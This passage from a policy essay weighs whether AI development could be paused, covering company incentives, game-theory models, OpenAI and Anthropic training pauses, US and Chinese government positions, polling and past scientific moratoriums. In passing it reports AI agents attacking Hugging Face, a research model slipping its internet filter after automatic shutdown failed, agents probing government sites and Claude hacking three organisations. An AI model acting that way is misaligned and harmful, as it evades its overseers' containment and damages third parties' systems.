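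Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument the same day. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, so companies have a strong incentive to improve alignment. He expects trust to become one of the main differences between agents. He also mentioned companies' liability if their models cause harm, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

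Few people would keep using an agent that emptied their bank account, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on this kind of pressure from customers. The argument is much weaker when the agent harms someone else. Customers, including fraudsters, want agents that do what they ask, so competition rewards obedience even when the user means to hurt a third person.

Some harms involve no customer. Nobody had bought a service from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Under30CEO mentions a case from ordinary software, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights worldwide in 2024. The stranded passengers had not chosen CrowdStrike, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Investors have evidently forgiven the company. Its shares rose nearly 14% in one day in September 2026, during the argument over slowing AI, according to Asianet Newsable's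 *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

Zuckerberg's point about liability is stronger than his point about customers, because courts can make a company pay people who were never its customers. But liability comes from law, so his point gives little support to the claim that markets can manage alone.

The delay of Muse shows that a company may postpone a product its customters might distrust. Customers can't see training or the use of a model inside the company, so the delay isn't evidence that they can restrain either. But Huang and Zuckerberg have a good argument against regulating every product, because competition may correct a fault sooner than a regulator would when the buyer bears the harm and can recognise it.

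### Who would control the halt

Belrose feared that a worldwide authority strong enough to stop AI research could make permanent tyranny more likely, and considered such tyranny a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Bostrom describes less dramatic ways a halt could go wrong. A government might exempt national security work, so that development continued in the military with less public scrutiny and made it easier for leaders to seize power with AI's help. A short moratorium might also become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. If the people in charge are always fairly healthy and not very old, each new group of leaders will have a personal reason to wait a little longer.

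Critics also fear that restrictions would benefit the companies already in front. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares the senator's proposal to India's "License Raj", a permit system under which big firms hired lawyers and befriended officials while small firms failed to grow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same complaint about Amodei's proposals. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, writing that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective."

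How much the leading companies would gain depends on the rule. If a halt stopped only training beyond the current frontier, smaller companies could still catch up. A limit below the frontier, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would help the leaders much more, because they could keep selling their best models while the law stopped newcomers from using as much computation to train rivals. Licences also favour large companies if every applicant has to pay the same legal costs.

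Supporters of a halt can answer that unrestricted development concentrates power as well. If superintelligence is as powerful as both sides suppose, the first company or government to control it could dominate everyone else. Zuckerberg says that a good future depends on "the right balance of power", and that Meta puts most of its computing power into serving people instead of racing towards self-improving AI, but nothing obliges his competitors to do the same.

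The state can intervene even without a new authority, as the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A law that specified when officials could act, and for how long, might leave less room for abuse than improvised orders like that one.

Several proposals try to limit the authority in this way. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down. According to a Chinese news report, *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (Bao, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system showed signs of escaping control in a way that could cause catastrophic harm. An expiry date, like the one in Finke's five-year treaty, would force governments to justify each extension.

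The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI, so a start-up would avoid most of the cost. It would also allow emergency shutdown orders. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reports that critics objected almost at once that a regulator could move the thresholds, and imagined what a hostile White House might do with them. He thinks some of these critics want an impossible law, one that prevents catastrophes without ever imposing a hard restriction on anyone.

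The bill also carries the opposite danger, that it might go unenforced. It would make a single Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement and permanently override state laws on the subject. Mowshowitz points out that if that official did nothing, nobody else could enforce it.

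## Whether companies hold back when it costs them

Until a government enforces such rules, any slowdown depends on what the companies choose to do. Several delayed work in 2026 but kept releasing stronger models. Whether short delays could become a long halt depends partly on why a company that says it wants to slow down would keep going.

### Two ways to model the choice

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both, two companies each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers stand for how good an outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its share of any danger.

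| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both continue | 1 each | 2 each |
| One pauses and the other continues | 0 for the one that pauses, 4 for the other | 0 for the one that pauses, 3 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival pauses gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is worth 1 more in either case, so both companies continue and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paused together. A promise to pause doesn't help, because the company that makes it still gains by breaking it. A penalty greater than 1 for continuing reverses the choice. With a penalty of 2, continuing would be worth 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival continues, compared with 3 and 0 for pausing.

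The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare. Here, a company that expects its rival to pause wants to pause too, because pausing together is worth 4 to it and continuing while the rival pauses is worth 3. But if it pauses alone, it gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is above 2/3. A company that puts the chance at 60% will continue, because continuing is worth 2.6 and pausing is worth 2.4. At 80% it will pause, because pausing is worth 3.2 and continuing is worth 2.8.

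If the companies are in a stag hunt, evaluators inside each one might be enough to produce a pause, because a company that knows its rival has stopped will want to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company with the same knowledge would keep going unless it faced a penalty.

Public calls for a slowdown can't show whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A better test would be whether a company stopped when it was sure its rivals had stopped and nobody could punish it for continuing. Stopping would suggest a stag hunt, while using the time to get ahead would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Records of how executives decide on training runs would also help, because they could show whether companies continue only out of fear of being left behind, as in a stag hunt, or also because they hope to leave their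 rivals behind, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Real companies face the choice again every few months, which can make cooperation easier. Suppose two companies in a prisoner's dilemma have both paused, and each will resume development permanently if the other does. A company that resumes first gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by staying paused if the chance of each further round is above one in three. But this reasoning fails if a one-round lead is enough to win the contest, as it might be if AI did all the AI research.

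### Promises with exits

A written promise could give rivals some confidence that a company will stop. However, according to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025 so that it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Such a clause might deter a rival from skipping safeguards, because the rival would know it could gain only a brief advantage. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

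Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company removed this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, and separates what it will do itself from what it recommends to the industry. It had previously dropped a narrower promise. When Obsolete asked about that one in 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

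Anthropic argues, in effect, that a company that pauses alone gets 0, which is true in both games. That is a good reason not to promise a long pause alone, but it doesn't count against promising to pause if the main rivals do the same.

Other companies had promised less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic, which had not yet removed its commitment, came first with 34%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could order or veto them. Several measured risk relative to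 their competitors, so if they all became more careless together, none would break its policy. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, which may differ from what they do.

A law can penalize a company for breaking a written promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine is almost certainly smaller than what a leading company would gain by continuing development. It also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, such as a promise to consider pausing, because these are hard to violate.

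### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's framework also contained a firmer promise to pause development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of danger, Fortune (2026) reports. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in hacking. It told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

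According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and did smaller runs first. By the company's account that run was still only planned, though Rodriguez describes this as pausing OpenAI's biggest training run. OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining.

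OpenAI wanted time to secure the computers on which it trains and tests models, and to extend its monitoring. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it had already stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and then let each kind of work resume separately. It mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The new monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it covers.

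On 18 August, the day it published this account, OpenAI said it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company presents the revision as an extension of its safeguards, but a company that can rewrite its own promise can also remove it, even after keeping it once.

OpenAI paused again around 25 September. Five days earlier, a research model had found a gap in the filter that kept it off the internet and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had checked its repairs and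 tested them against further attacks. It abandoned the model and planned a new run, so it lost at least part of what it had spent on the old one.

OpenAI set no end date for this pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it expects to "hit pause" again when other problems appear. On 28 September, OpenAI also stopped the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

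OpenAI has also withdrawn a model from its own staff. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. A pause like this stops internal use, which can continue when a company only postpones a release.

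### Anthropic's delays

Infobae reports that Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week in February 2025, while it was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and that Amodei called the decision painful. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he gives no figures.

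In the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused some training as well, after its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused the riskier environments in which unreleased models practise tasks. That pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. During it, the company built a monitor designed so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

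The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is the closest to a moratorium, because it postpones the training of a new model and not just its sale. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

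Before it sold shares to the public in November, the company also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. It wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The two delays may overlap, so their lengths can't simply be added. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The cost of the delay will depend mostly on what those competitors release before the new model is ready.

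### What continued

The companies kept releasing models in the two months after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1. Rodriguez says OpenAI released Astra even though the researchers who tested it had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

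These releases don't prove the calls were insincere. Amodei had asked for rules that would bind everybody, and much of the work on the November models was probably complete by then. But neither company treated its chief executive's warning as a reason to delay a release.

Anthropic also kept buying computing power. Between May and October 2026, it signed or amended several contracts for chips with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before dates from November, after the summer's pauses. Progress might have been faster without the delays, but they did not make the company slower than it had been a year earlier.

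### Rivals, rent and shareholders

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Customers notice the difference quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, while models that anyone can download trailed the best ones that customers pay for by only about four months. If a company stopped improving its models for six months, its customers might be able to download something better.

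As AI does more of the research, a company that pauses alone could fall behind much faster. Rodriguez reports that, by OpenAI's figure, its agents do about three days of work for each day a human researcher works. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor had fully automated its research, with thousands of copies of a model working around the clock, it might do several months' worth of research in that month, and the gap would keep growing.

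In the stag hunt, this raises the trust needed for a pause. Suppose a company that paused alone would lose 3 instead of getting 0. Pausing would then be worth 7p − 3 on average, where p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival pauses, and the company would pause only if p were above 5/6 instead of 2/3. So companies that mean to stop together may find it easier to build the necessary trust before AI automates their research than after.

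Contracts for computing power create a different pressure. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of this may not be fixed. TechCentral.ie reports that since late 2025 the company has agreed to pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, and that contracts it could cancel or has only planned would nearly double that total.

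The SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available. The company expects that to happen in December, in the middle of its pretraining delay, and it has to pay whether or not it trains a new model. These payments do not make a short delay ruinous, because Anthropic can use many of the same chips to serve customers. A long halt is harder to afford because the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, needs more customers to cover its commitments, and says each new version of Claude has increased sales.

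Anthropic would still owe these bills if every company stopped together. No rival could then take its customers with a better model, but it would have to earn the money from the models it already had. Whether it could do so depends on how much of those models' value is still unused. Amodei guesses that businesses use only 5% or 10% of that value. If he is right, a joint halt would be much easier to finance.

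Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial offering on record. In its prospectus, the company had said that its success depends largely on having the most advanced models, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One day's trading is only weak evidence that shareholders will accept delays, since investors may have been reacting to something else or hoping that the rules he proposed would hold back rivals. But it counts against the idea that any delay automatically lowers a company's share price.

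### Competition law

A company that decides alone to delay its model runs little legal risk from competition law, but the risk grows when rivals agree to delay together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. TechSpot traces the suit partly to Altman's support for Amodei's call.

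The subscribers have a difficult case to make. People who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, and companies with a secret agreement to hold back their products would probably not have released new flagship models two months later. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage the private talks in which companies might learn whether their rivals would really stop.

Legal risk can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, each company gets 4 if both pause, 3 if it continues alone and 2 if both continue. If a joint pause brought each company an expected legal cost of 1.5, pausing together would be worth only 2.5. Each company would then do better by continuing, whatever the other did, although both would still prefer a joint pause to racing. A waiver of the kind Amodei has asked for would restore the stag hunt, but it would not help companies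 that were in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

### Short delays alone and long delays together

Neither game predicts the pauses of 2026. In both, a company that pauses alone gets the worst possible result, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each did so several times. This is probably because a delay of a few weeks is a different choice from the one in the table. When rivals are months apart, a company that delays for a few weeks loses only part of its lead. In return, it gets things it wants for its own sake, such as research computers that its models can't break out of, protection for weights that thieves could sell, and fewer incidents of hacking other people's systems that it has to apologize for publicly.

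Most of the delays fit this explanation. They followed an accident, a worrying test result or a fear of theft, and each company decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Anthropic's six-week delay fits less well, because Amodei said that no incident prompted it. It is the best evidence that a leading company will accept some delay for a general reason, but six weeks is well within the usual gap between competitors.

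Amodei thinks researchers need a year or two, which is several times longer than that gap. A company that stopped alone for that long would lose its lead, and with it much of the revenue that pays for its chips. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 suggests that either would accept this. Their short pauses may still make a longer one easier, because staff have now practised stopping a training run, deciding what may continue and setting conditions for restarting.

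Nobody has yet tested a long joint delay. The closest case was in late September, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models. Its rivals could have stopped too, but Meta introduced Muse Wonder less than three weeks later. However, OpenAI was fixing its own faults, gave no date for resuming, and did not ask anyone to join. A competitor therefore had little reason to treat the pause as an offer, and would have continued in either game.

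Anthropic's delay gives rivals a clearer signal, because it has a stated length and concerns the start of a new model. If OpenAI or Google postponed its next pretraining run to match, without a law requiring it, that would be the first good evidence for the stag hunt. Their lawyers might advise against it, since the subscribers suing them could use a matching delay as evidence.

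## Whether governments would impose a halt

A government can order every company on its territory to stop at the same time, so no company would have to fear pausing alone. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so a worldwide halt would need both governments to take part. As of December 2026, the American president refuses even a slowdown, and the Chinese government has not proposed one.

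### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei published the first essay on pacing. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep the lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning the race to help address the risks. He accepted that some regulation was needed but proposed none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't name.

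Trump soon went further, calling the companies' concerns "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang and writing that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, made a better argument, writing that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026, but only for a few weeks at a time, while Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two.

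Trump has not changed his position since. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration now says "superintelligence", or SI, where most people say AI, so when he writes that he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence, he may mean AI in general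 and not the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

His own figure for the American lead weakens his argument, because if American companies are a year or more ahead, they could slow down for several months and still be ahead. His disbelief in the danger better explains the refusal, since he sees no reason to give up any of the lead to prevent something he doesn't expect to happen. A new estimate of China's progress is therefore unlikely to change his mind, but a serious accident might.

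### Beijing's answer to Amodei

In his September essay, Amodei said that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also asked the US government to keep China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

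Chinese officials replied mainly to those requests. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly.

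Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. This is a hard question for Amodei to answer, because a halt that froze every company at its present level would keep American companies in the lead. China might accept that if it expected to fall further behind anyway, but would have little reason to if it expected to catch up.

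Chinese leaders do talk about the danger. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports Xi saying at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control", and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. But neither offered to slow down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. When other world leaders proposed controls on AI that week, neither country joined them, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

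Beijing's reply is good evidence that it would reject a slowdown that came with American chip controls. But it provides little evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer without those controls, because Washington has never made one.

### A hotline for AI accidents

At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and began a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, spread good methods for testing advanced models, and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this on television, and neither government put it in a written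 statement.

If agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI broke into Chinese computers, an American official could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident before anyone there took it for an attack. The channel does not limit what anyone may train, and two countries racing each other need it as much as two that have agreed to stop.

One encouraging precedent is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for nearly five years, while the United States and China have announced no talks about limiting AI training.

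### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed on 17–23 February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question on 24–28 September, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These similar results do not show that the summer's accidents changed nobody's mind, because Pew's respondents could say they were unsure, while the three answers in the later poll account for nearly everyone.

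Neither question mentioned a policy. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a ban, a slower pace, or just protection for truck drivers' jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a more relevant poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September. Americans wanted to slow development, but very few wanted to stop it altogether.

The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the 2023 open letter, found more support for a moratorium in a survey of 2,000 US adults it commissioned, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. That condition makes the proposal hard to refuse, since few people will say they want AI that hasn't been proved safe. A question that mentioned China or delayed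 medicines would probably have drawn less support. On the other hand, the survey came before the accidents of 2026.

These two results can both be true, because a person may reject a permanent stop but accept a halt that ends when developers meet a condition. Most proposed moratoriums are conditional in this way, so the small number of people who want a permanent stop counts against them less than it first seems to.

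In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults also said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, but slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Competition with China, Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown, is therefore not the public's main concern, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Republicans care more about the competition, and only 54% of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose Democrats, 21% chose Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

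AI also mattered in the midterm elections of November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects that people may worry about for different reasons. Voters also passed dozens of local measures against data centres, but Landes (2026) judges in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that they were thinking mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. People can vote against a nearby data centre without having an opinion about frontier training.

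### The prospects of a ban in Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote the day after the election that their agenda should begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Casar, who leads the party's progressive caucus in Congress, replied "Yes!", as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports. It is still unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the Sanders and Casar bill, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The House and Senate versions are both in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

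Senate procedure is a bigger obstacle than the committee. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. A ban would therefore need Republican votes before it reached Trump. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody voted. A ban before his term ends in January 2029 would require him to change his mind or a large part of his party to vote against him.

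Milder laws have a better chance of passing than a halt. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt a risk management framework. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* also says the election made safety legislation more likely. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still expects an "uphill battle", partly because Congress moves more slowly than AI develops. Meanwhile, the Democrats can hold hearings and open investigations without the president's signature. If hearings uncovered an accident that a company had kept quiet, they might do more to bring about a halt than the bill itself.

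Congress could also let an agency order a temporary halt, as Amodei proposes, without ordering one itself. Trump might find this easier to sign than a ban because he would control the power and would not have to use it, though the next president would inherit it.

### Three earlier halts

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before, with mixed results.

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying drug resistance or genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The scientists stopped voluntarily, and they gave up little by doing so. The halt delayed a few kinds of experiment by some months, before any company had a product to sell. Cheating would have been nearly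 pointless, because publishing the result would have revealed the breach, and the scientists in the few laboratories capable of the work knew one another. Nobody is known to have cheated. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the halt after seven months. They agreed that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and that the most dangerous ones should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Scientists found it harder to comply once there was money in the field. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the institutes had not yet certified.

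Gain-of-function research changes a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. The pause applied to roughly 20 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them. Scientists lost grants and time, but the government itself lost very little. Officials could look for breaches in grant applications and progress reports, but they had no such records for work that others funded. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a process to review such experiments before funding them. The scope of the pause was always in dispute. The National Institutes of Health allowed American-funded coronavirus experiments in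 Wuhan to continue because it judged that they fell outside the definition, and critics still reject that judgement. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so he has no objection in principle to halting science that he believes is dangerous.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive strontium from earlier tests had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. The treaty did little to limit them militarily, because they could go on testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders, because aircraft can collect the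 debris thousands of kilometres away. Small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators left underground testing out of the treaty largely because they could not agree on inspections. None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since, and the treaty is still in force. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. An earlier halt without a treaty had lasted almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

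### Which of those conditions AI shares

Only a few companies in two countries could train a model beyond the present frontier, just as only a few laboratories could join genes in 1974. Some of the people developing AI are also asking for restraint, as Paul Berg and the other signatories did that year in their letter on recombinant DNA.

AI companies would give up far more by stopping than Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. The scientists lost some months of research, while Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The AI companies look more like the insulin team of 1977 than Berg's group.

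The nuclear powers that signed the test ban kept a good substitute for the tests they gave up, which probably helped them agree to it. If a halt on AI covered only the largest pretraining runs, companies would also have a substitute in post-training. Governments would find such a halt easier to accept, but it might slow AI about as little as the test ban slowed the development of nuclear weapons.

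Breaches of a halt would be harder to detect than breaches of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. A training run scatters no radioactive debris, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips are computing. A company can also profit from a model without publishing its method, whereas a biologist has to publish to get credit for an experiment.

Both biological pauses ended when somebody wrote rules under which the work could resume. The scientists at Asilomar could write theirs in four days partly because they already knew how to contain a bacterium, with sealed cabinets, filtered air and strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers don't know how to contain a system smarter than they are, so a halt would have to last until they learned how, unless governments tired of waiting and ended it sooner.

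The gain-of-function pause is the most hopeful case for people who want a halt, because it shows that governments don't always wait for a catastrophe. The accidents that preceded it had killed nobody. But the White House was stopping its own grants, with no large industry to fight it and little fear that a rival country would get ahead.

### Whether China would take the lead

American fears about China center on the US lead in AI, and ChinaTalk has compiled several groups' estimates of that lead. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage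 alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation.

ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides copying a model's outputs, a company some months behind can buy the leaders' training data and practice tasks after the price has dropped, and use methods that others have already paid to prove. It may also steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than six and a half months.

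#### If American companies slowed their training

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table uses this to estimate how much of the lead would remain if American companies cut the compute they use for new models and Chinese companies did not. The last two columns show two possibilities, because nobody knows whether Chinese companies would go on recovering half of the gap, whatever its size, or a fixed six and a half months.

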